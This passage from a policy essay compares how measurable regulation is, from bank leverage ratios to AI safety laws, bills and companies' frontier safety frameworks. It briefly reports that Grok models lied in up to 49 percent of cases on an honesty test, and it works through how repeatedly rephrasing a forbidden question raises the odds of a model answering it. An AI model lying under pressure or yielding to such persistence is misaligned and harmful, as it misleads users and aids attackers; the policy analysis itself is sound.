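Large banks have also opposed minimum leverage ratios, which are very measurable. The ratio is a bank's capital divided by the sum of its total assets and some other commitments, without adjusting for risk. An outsider can calculate it from a few published figures, without a scenario or model. Since 2018 the eight largest American banking groups have had to maintain a ratio of at least 5 percent, and their main banking subsidiaries 6 percent.

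Banks' main complaint about this rule is reasonable. A bank needs no capital for $100 billion of US government bonds under the risk-weighted rules, but under a 5 percent leverage ratio it needs $5 billion, the same as for $100 billion of risky business loans. A bank constrained by the leverage ratio therefore has a reason to sell safe bonds and make risky loans. In Diver's terms, the rule is transparent but not very congruent with its purpose. Its defenders reply that risk weights are often wrong, and that a crude limit is useful because it does not depend on them.

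In November 2025 regulators loosened the rule. According to FindKnowDo's *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements*, Greg Baer, the head of the Bank Policy Institute, welcomed the fact that a "risk-insensitive leverage ratio" would no longer be the binding requirement. The same article cites Barr's figure of a $219 billion reduction in the capital required at the largest groups' banking subsidiaries. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, Cook (2025) declined to support the change because of this reduction, after hoping to support a smaller one. Barr added in his dissent that the change would help the biggest banks expand at the expense of community and regional banks.

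This episode fits the exposure hypothesis, but it fits the cost hypothesis equally well, because the leverage ratio was often the requirement that constrained the banks. Measurability does not seem to have been the problem for smaller banks. Since 2020, banks with less than $10 billion of assets have been able to choose a simple leverage ratio of 9 percent in place of the risk-weighted rules. Many have, though far from all, and small banks' trade groups have asked for a lower figure rather than a different kind of rule. The ratio is a safe harbour that spares small banks from calculating risk weights. In November 2025 regulators proposed reducing it to 8 percent, and the Fed's governors unanimously approved the final changes in April 2026.

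Banks have some room to game even a leverage ratio. Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, found that foreign banks withdrew about $170 billion from one American lending market just before the end of each quarter. Many of them had to report their leverage only for the last day of the quarter. American rules use daily averages for most assets, which makes this trick much less useful.

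### Banks' own risk models

Large banks have been much keener on requirements that they can calculate with their own models. In 1993 the Basel Committee, a group of bank regulators from major economies, proposed a standard formula for trading risks. Banks objected that their internal models were more accurate, and in 1996 the committee let them use those models if supervisors approved. In 2004 it extended the approach to ordinary loans.

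Banks' internal models produce exact numbers, but outsiders often disagree with them. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. It estimated that differences in their models could move a bank's reported capital ratio from 10 percent to as low as 8 or as high as 12. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared American banks that lent jointly to the same borrower. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk for the same loan, which made their ratios look better.

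Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, also found that German banks' models systematically underestimated how often loans would default. Yet the banks charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. Large banks gained the most, because small ones could rarely afford to build the models.

The control hypothesis fits these preferences best. Large banks accepted complicated numbers that they calculated themselves, but objected to numbers from a secret model and to officials' judgements about their planning. The banks' own models may capture some risks better than a standard formula, so preferring them is not necessarily self-serving.

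In 2023 American regulators proposed to make the largest banks replace their internal models for credit risk with published formulas, which outsiders could check more easily. Banks fought the plan with an unusually public campaign that included television advertisements. But the plan would also have raised capital requirements by about 16 percent, so they would probably have opposed it in any form. The regulators dropped it, and in March 2026 they proposed new capital rules. Barr explained in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026) that he supported many of the provisions but voted against the package because, combined with the stress-test changes, it would lower the capital that banks had to hold.

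## How AI companies have responded to proposed laws

Experts don't yet have a measure of how dangerous an AI model is that they trust as much as a car's exhaust reading, or even a bank's capital ratio. The many numbers in American and European laws on the most powerful models (frontier models) mostly determine which developers a law covers and how large a harm counts as a catastrophe, and a company can't fail them the way a car fails an exhaust test. Companies' reactions to these laws are therefore fairly good evidence of whether they accept open-ended duties, but much weaker evidence of whether they would fight a pass/fail metric.

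The table gives the main figures. An operation is one basic arithmetic step in training a model.

| Law or code | Developers covered | Harm that counts as a catastrophe | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, final version (vetoed 2024) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Mass casualties, or $500 million in damage | Take reasonable care |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
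| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | Over $100 million in training costs | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Put "appropriate" safeguards in place |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter (2025) | Generally over 10²⁵ operations | No figure | Set measurable risk tiers and act on them |

### SB 1047 and reasonable care

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the bill would have required developers to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut down any covered model they controlled. Developers would have chosen most of the plan's details themselves. A first violation could have cost a developer up to 10 percent of what it had spent on computing power to train the model.

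An earlier version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, and stated that this did not mean full or even practical certainty. Opponents nevertheless treated this open-ended standard as an absolute one. One of their main objections was that developers would have to prove or guarantee the safety of every possible use, which researchers at Caltech called "virtually impossible".

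Legislators replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", which courts have interpreted for centuries. Brookings thought the change would probably lead to less rigorous safety work but more legal certainty. It made the duty both more lenient and more predictable, so a company could have welcomed it for either reason.

The most significant amendment limited when the state attorney general could sue a developer for negligent safety practices. Earlier versions allowed such lawsuits before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the legislature to change this, and the final version allowed them only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. Anthropic argued that officials did not yet know enough to prescribe safety practices, and it wanted courts to consider the quality of a company's own safety plan when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable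 care.

This change greatly weakened the duty without altering its wording. Suppose a developer's carelessness creates a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year. Under the earlier version, an attorney general who found out could sue immediately. Under the final version, she would usually have no case in the 99 years out of 100 without a catastrophe. As in the earlier example, enforcement this weak can make a firm prefer an open-ended standard.

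After the amendments, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Google registered as "oppose unless amended", Meta registered "concerns", and OpenAI wrote that the federal government should make such rules. Trade groups and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, while Elon Musk of xAI supported it.

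Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, even though a smaller model might be just as dangerous.

Most of the industry fought a vague duty, which counts against the idea that companies accept open-ended oversight. Their opposition is more striking because, as Brookings pointed out, developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under ordinary negligence law. But the bill also added audits, a shutdown requirement and a public official with a reason to sue, and companies could object to any of these however the duty was worded.

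### Laws that hold companies to their own promises

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, dropped the duty of reasonable care. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The framework states which risks or capabilities trigger which safeguards, and each company decides what to put in its own.

Legislators weakened the bill further before passing it. They removed a requirement for independent audits, which would not have started until 2030, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, which left only a handful of companies with the full set of duties.

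Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Meta called the bill a step in the right direction after the legislature had passed it. OpenAI instead asked Newsom for a safe harbour that would treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubted that the company cared about harmonising the rules, because it had never set out clear principles for federal regulation. He suspected that it just wanted fewer bills.

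Opponents of SB 1047 warned that it would ruin start-ups and send developers to jail. According to Transformer, their complaints about SB 53 concerned paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws, and they raised them mostly in Wiener's office rather than in newspapers. Judging their resistance by public statements would therefore underestimate it.

The worry about trade secrets fits the exposure hypothesis better than most of what companies said about SB 1047, because SB 53 makes companies publish information that outsiders can use against them. However, most of these companies already published similar documents voluntarily, though inconsistently, so the law exposed little new information.

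SB 53 is also unusual because each company determines how measurable its own obligations are. Outsiders can easily tell whether a company kept a promise to test every new model for biological risks at least 14 days before release, but they probably can't tell whether it kept a promise to assess serious risks "as appropriate". The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its framework, so precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. Transformer adds that published policies could help judges decide what reasonable care means in later lawsuits, much as employers' complaint procedures did in discrimination cases.

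California could reduce this incentive by requiring more detail. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi (2026) treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how the law works for years.

New York legislators started with a stricter bill, the version of the RAISE Act that they passed in June 2025. Salib (2025) explains in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* that it required developers to publish a safety plan and to use "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of catastrophe. Penalties ran from $10 million to $30 million. Trade groups representing Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed the bill. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised its unclear definitions and the size of its fines.

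Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. Meanwhile, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigned against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores. Illinois followed in 2026 with a similar law, SB 315, which Anthropic also supported.

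Companies thus resisted a duty that judges would have interpreted and were much more comfortable with one they could largely write themselves. The control hypothesis predicts this, but so does the cost hypothesis, because the second duty carried fines a tenth as large. New York's changes would be better evidence if Hochul had kept the original penalties.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful general-purpose models an open-ended duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it can rely on it to show regulators that they are meeting their obligations, while others have to show this in some other way.

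OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had already lobbied against the rules behind the Code, mostly in private. The European start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha had also lobbied, and persuaded the French and German governments to oppose the rules in 2023.

Independent experts wrote three drafts of the Code between November 2024 and March 2025 and published the final version in July. Two of the changes affected how much companies would have to measure:

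- The early drafts planned performance indicators to go with the commitments. The final version has none.
- The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third moved it to a list of risks that companies only had to consider, and the final version names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

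The final version of the Code still requires each signatory to define measurable risk tiers, based mostly on what a model can do, and to decide in advance what risk it will accept. Each company chooses where its tiers begin, so the Code requires measurability without setting a common standard.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code, though Google warned that parts of it could slow approvals or reveal trade secrets. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the rest, including the rules on copyright. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went well beyond the act.

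xAI's choice is perhaps the most informative of these. If measurable safety commitments had been what companies disliked most, one would expect them to reject the safety chapter first. But the law already required them to manage systemic risks, and a company that chooses its own tiers gives up fairly little by signing.

Vague rules can also make it easier for a company to stay silent about incidents. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that it is unclear what this duty covers. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and has not said whether it told the EU about a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. LawAI suggests that the legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. A precise definition of a serious incident would make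 it much easier to tell whether OpenAI broke the law.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans for federal law

In June 2026, two leading AI companies each published a plan for a federal law. Both supported binding rules for companies like themselves, and they disagreed mainly about what the government could do with the results of its tests.

OpenAI's plan would require developers to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, evaluate each frontier model before release. Khan (2026) reviewed the plan line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* and found that its provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability relied on the phrase "severe risk" without defining it. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. The yearly audit would check whether a company had followed its own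 framework, and the company would decide which parts of its public reports to black out.

The plan was more specific about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Khan warned that Congress could cancel the working state laws years before anyone developed the tests meant to replace them.

The criticism that OpenAI was precise about its own protection and vague about its obligations is partly fair, but nobody could have supplied some of the missing definitions. Researchers have no accepted way to measure loss of control over a model, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. In its plan, OpenAI asked CAISI to work out these measurements with the companies, which would give the companies some control over them. OpenAI also rejected a blanket safe harbour from liability for severe harms, but did not say how that liability would work.

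Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's plan. The framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compared the proposal to the rules for aircraft. He wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed independent tests.

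The framework comes close to recommending measurability in the sense used here. Under it, readers of a company's public risk report should be able to reach roughly the same conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. It also proposes standards for the evaluators who check these reports, possibly with licences, and random assignment of evaluators so that companies can't choose the most lenient ones.

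Anthropic offered several options for when a government agency could block a model. The agency could act if the developer had not published the required reports, or if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access. Outsiders could check most of these conditions fairly easily. The agency could also act if the developer or the evaluator found that the model posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", which involves much more judgement. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court, and could stop it from acting on its own assessment of risk.

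### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It grew out of a discussion draft that, according to the Cato Institute, also covered subjects such as energy and education. The act would require independent evaluators to assess companies' models and safety practices for catastrophic risk, and would set standards and licensing requirements for those evaluators. It would override state laws on frontier AI but leave others, such as child safety laws, in place. How measurable companies' obligations are would depend a lot on what the evaluators have to check.

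In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a more open-ended approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge this in federal court. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading the talks. They had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

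To developers, the Senate plan combines a vague duty with a powerful official who interprets it. The control and certainty hypotheses both predict that they would strongly resist that combination.

Something similar had happened to Anthropic in June, when the Commerce Department ordered it to get government approval before foreign nationals could use two of its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described this as an unprecedented use of export-control law. Anthropic responded by blocking access for all users, and the Cato Institute complained that the government had given no public explanation.

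### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. The draft contained exact numbers, but they limited the government. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, lists the conditions for blocking a model:

- The risk must be foreseeable and imminent.
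- It must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.
- It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that all of this was true, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

In the other cases, governments proposed a standard and companies reacted to it. Here Anthropic chose the form of the standard itself, which makes its draft useful evidence. It was willing to put numbers in a safety law, so a blanket dislike of numbers can't explain the resistance. But the Commerce Department, rather than Anthropic, has to meet the numerical threshold. If the department tried to block a model that threatened $900 million in damage, the developer could win by showing that the damage fell below the threshold.

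The decision is also less measurable than it seems, because the figures set how large the harm must be but not how likely. Two evaluators could agree that a model has a 5 percent chance of enabling a cyberattack that does $20 billion in damage, which is easily large enough, and still disagree about whether that chance makes the harm "foreseeable and imminent". A court would have to decide, as it would under a duty of reasonable care.

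*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) collected the main criticisms of the draft. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

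This could change the outcome of a case. Suppose blocking a model would cost its developer and users $3 billion, while leaving it available creates a 10 percent chance of $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so blocking the model is worth it. A judge who followed only the listed considerations would count the $3 billion cost but not the expected damage. In practice the judge would already have found an imminent risk of over $1 billion and would probably not ignore it, but the wording still favours the developer.

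Critics also objected that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Evaluators would register with the department and certify themselves, and the developers they evaluate could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Because the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, only Congress could strengthen the rules later.

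These omissions are the best evidence in the draft for the original claim about measurability. A federal standard for what counts as safe could eventually have become a pass/fail metric for developers, and Anthropic's draft ruled that out while setting precise limits on the government. The June framework had suggested that an agency publish standards for evaluators and perhaps license them. But Hashim thought the draft's rules on security, models that escape containment and automated AI research were better than those in the FRONTIER Act. The draft also included some precise obligations. According to Stanciuc, evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

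### Anthropic's reply

An Anthropic spokesperson first described the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A few days later, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, gave a fuller reply. Mowshowitz quotes this reply at length and answers it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

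Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the thresholds directly from California law, and that it was probably time to look at them again. In SB 53, the California law, they help define which risks a company has to assess and report on, so setting them high does the public fairly little harm, but in Anthropic's draft they determine when the government may stop a model. A threshold that is reasonable for a reporting duty can therefore be much too high for emergency action.

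Mowshowitz described such thresholds as a compromise between people worried about AI, who want them lower, and the industry, which wants them higher. He argued that the balance of power had shifted and that lawmakers now had real examples to work with from recent incidents.

Cimino said that the power to block a model was substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to the way courts deal with urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz replied that under workplace law the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it in court, since some AI disasters could not be undone.

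Cimino also promised to revise the language on preemption to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. On 7 December 2026, Amodei said he had not read the draft himself. He said his staff had gone further than intended after some congressional offices asked for legislative language, and that the part on preemption was too broad. He added that the company's position on regulation had not changed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

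Fear of arbitrary officials probably explains much of the draft. Hashim saw the draft as an attempt at self-protection by a company the government had targeted. This fits Montagnes and Wolton's argument that firms may object to discretion because they don't know who will exercise it. But that fear is hard to separate from commercial interest, because a high threshold and a heavy burden of proof protect a company from any administration, whether reckless or careful.

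### Would any law be too vague?

Companies and their allies have criticised nearly all these laws as vague. Salib argued in 2025 that such complaints easily become objections to any law. He was answering the commentators Kevin Frazier, Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, who said they wanted targeted regulation of catastrophic risks but opposed the bills on offer. Frazier had complained that terms in the RAISE Act such as "appropriate" and "unreasonable" were ambiguous.

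Salib accepted that the terms were ambiguous. But every law contains some broad terms, and he thought broad terms had an advantage when nobody yet knew the best precautions. Under SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, companies could choose whichever safeguards interfered least with their products. A more precise law would have taken that choice away. He concluded that a critic should be able to describe a better-drafted law and give some reason to think Congress would pass it.

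One check on his argument is what the same companies said about precise requirements. Meta complained about both precise and vague ones. In February 2025 one of its executives said that the draft EU Code would impose "unworkable and technically unfeasible requirements", and that July the company rejected the final version partly because of its legal uncertainties. Both complaints could be true of different parts of the code, but together they suggest that Meta would have signed few versions of it.

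Anthropic has also objected both to detailed rules and to unclear ones. In 2024 it opposed detailed rules enforced before any harm, and in 2025 Clark criticised the RAISE Act for unclear definitions. Amodei explains the earlier position by writing that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed laws would probably have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding tests. Anthropic later proposed such tests, which makes its earlier argument more believable than it would be from a company that had never supported any version of them.

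Google, Meta and OpenAI still did not support SB 1047 after its sponsors made it more precise. The sponsors had narrowed the definition of a catastrophe caused by AI to exclude cases where a model had only provided information available elsewhere, and had clarified which models a developer had to be able to shut down. OpenAI and Anthropic found New York's bill acceptable after Hochul had brought it into line with SB 53 and cut the fines. In these two cases, companies seem to have cared more about the strength of the duty than the clarity of its wording, as did the employers who kept fighting the ergonomics rule after OSHA had made it more precise.

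Still, some complaints about vagueness are justified. Khan points to a 2022 federal law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, the government had not settled which incidents companies had to report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that governments still disagree on the definitions and scope of frontier AI law, and that such disagreements have often delayed legislation. OpenAI's own plan would override state laws that address "the same frontier safety risks". Khan expects companies and states to fight over that phrase in court for years unless Congress defines it.

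## How AI companies write their own safety thresholds

Several AI companies set safety thresholds for themselves before any law required them to. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and sixteen companies agreed to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twelve companies had frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Nobody told these companies what form their thresholds should take, so the frameworks are good evidence of what companies choose on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic still mostly choose the form themselves, because they deal with legal requirements in separate documents such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

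Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which METR found in nine of the twelve. Each threshold describes an ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, that would trigger further safeguards or a halt if a model had it.

### Thresholds from five companies

The table lists the thresholds from most to least measurable. The wording comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and separate comparisons by METR and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

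| Company and version | Threshold | What two outsiders could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lies in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a test called MASK | Very little, given the results |
| Anthropic, July 2026, AI research | Models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or AI research causes "double the rate of progress" | How fast AI would have progressed otherwise |
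| OpenAI, April 2025, cyberattacks | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help | How many is "many", and which systems are hardened |
| Anthropic, July 2026, weapons | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons | How much help is significant |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, weapons | The model's help to attackers with low to medium resources adds "expected harm at severe scale" | How to estimate the harm, and what is severe |
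| Meta, July 2025 | The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Whether attackers could have managed without it |

Suppose 40 percent of novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure with a model's help, compared with 25 percent of those with only a search engine. Two biologists could accept these figures and still disagree about whether the model helped "significantly". But nobody could reasonably dispute that xAI's model passes if it answers 40 of 1,000 restricted questions.

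The Future of Life Institute classed the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as mainly qualitative. The main exceptions were thresholds for automating AI research. OpenAI's most serious threshold in that area is developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Companies have good records of their own research, which probably makes its pace easier to quantify than an attacker's chance of making a weapon.

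Published wording can also be less precise than what a company uses internally. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic shared its list of specific weapons-related capabilities only with selected organisations. Meta withheld the details of how each of its scenarios could happen. Both companies had a plausible security reason, since a precise account of what makes a model dangerous could help an attacker.

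### The numbers xAI chose

xAI's thresholds come closest to pass/fail metrics, but they have little to do with catastrophe. MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. A model that lies in 49 percent of cases passes. According to xAI's model cards, Grok 4 lied in 43 percent of cases in August 2025 and one version of Grok 4.1 in 49 percent that November, so the company's models became less honest without crossing the line. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK says almost nothing about whether a model will cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of its own.

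The biology and chemistry threshold has a different weakness. Suppose an attacker rephrases a forbidden question 20 times, and the model answers each version with a probability of 5 percent. The attacker's chance of getting at least one answer is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Real refusals aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower, or much higher if the attacker finds a trick that works every time. Either way, an average over a set of questions doesn't measure how well the model resists a persistent person. The Future of Life Institute also found that xAI had not tied its numbers to particular threats or safeguards.

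xAI can also lower its answer rate fairly easily by training a model to refuse, much as a finance department could shorten a lease to stay under the 75 percent test. A company has less control over a capability threshold. Making a model worse at biology would probably make it worse at work that customers pay for.

xAI also left itself room not to use its numerical thresholds. Its *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, described quantitative thresholds that "could be used" to manage safety, and xAI promised an update within three months. It published the update in August, about three months late, and described thresholds it "may utilize" (xAI, 2025). It still announced quantitative thresholds in the December version, which it wrote to comply with California's law (xAI, 2025). In June 2026, xAI drew on the EU's Code of Practice for its list of risks and said it would check new risks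 against its "significance and severity thresholds" (xAI, 2026).

### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's first framework had more numbers than most. It required testing every three months and a safety buffer, so that tests would give warning before a model came within a factor of six, in effective computing power, of a dangerous level. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer. The new version extended the interval to six months and dropped the buffer. Anthropic said that the three-month deadline had led to rushed testing and that the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer.

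This appears to fit the exposure hypothesis, since Anthropic set itself numerical targets, visibly missed them and then relaxed them. But it reported the failures itself, and a three-day delay hardly affects safety. Its explanation is believable, though it would be more so if the company had relaxed the targets before missing them.

The changes in 2025 went in both directions. In March, Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, the lower one for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. In May, it narrowed its security standard to no longer require protecting its models from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was many users getting around the model's safeguards, and that a few employees capable of stealing the model added little risk.

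Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026. It had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally, because if careful companies paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace of development.

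The rewrite also replaced lists of required safeguards with a duty to make "a strong argument" that the risk is low. Anthropic concedes that "one actor's view of what constitutes good risk assessment" may differ greatly from another's, which comes close to saying that the new standard isn't very measurable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by the research institute GovAI, concluded that honesty about constraints was better than promises the company wouldn't keep. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

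Meanwhile, Anthropic made its threshold for AI research more exact in April. Version 3.0 had left unclear whether "doubling the rate of progress" meant faster progress or more productive researchers, so Anthropic specified that it meant faster progress. In its example, companies use 3 times as much computing power over a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that rate would fit two such years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

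In July, Anthropic settled another case. Suppose progress continues at ninefold a year but would have slowed to threefold without AI tools. AI has then doubled the rate, because two years of threefold progress now take one, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might be continuing rather than accelerating. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Each revision made it clearer, but the July one also excluded a situation that some readers would have considered dangerous.

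### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the company's levels to two, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* argues that this made them clearer, because each level now led to specific commitments. OpenAI also removed its threshold for persuasion, planning to handle persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model with suitable safeguards, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. Previously it had ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The old limit applied to the risk left over after safeguards, so the change for high-risk models was smaller than it sounds. The exception for rivals matters more here because outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has kept to a threshold that depends on competitors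 unless they can also assess the competitors' models.

OpenAI's thresholds are vague, but they have still constrained it somewhat. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September it had concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the threshold. OpenAI could probably have defended rating Astra only High, since nobody had defined how many systems counted as "many". It chose the reading that put more restrictions on its own work, which is hard to explain if vague wording exists only to let companies avoid their commitments.

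OpenAI has since said, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it will revise the framework. Like Anthropic, it is moving towards arguments instead of fixed tests. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. OpenAI acknowledged that it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

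Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions in September 2025 to identify the threats that needed the strictest treatment. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which trigger an assessment before a model reaches the more serious level. It also raised its security standard for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary. These changes made the framework stricter and made it apply sooner, both of which a company can do without adding a number.

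### What outside reviewers found

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research group SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

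Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept, stated as a probability and severity of harm. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a condition that outsiders could check. Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit tolerance would also make it easier to notice when a company weakened its standards. They found that companies had weakened several commitments without a clear justification.

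They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing promise on every criterion:

| Area | Best existing promises combined | Median company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% |

These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and they acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. Their benchmark is also demanding, because airlines and nuclear plants have had decades to develop their methods.

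The Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers companies' safety work more broadly. Anthropic again had the highest grade and led five of six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. Meta rose from sixth to fourth. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, like DeepSeek and Mistral, received a failing grade. xAI had published the most numerical thresholds, but this clearly did not give it a reputation for safety. The index covers far more than thresholds, so xAI's fall doesn't prove that its numbers were bad.

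### Why the industry says numbers are hard to set

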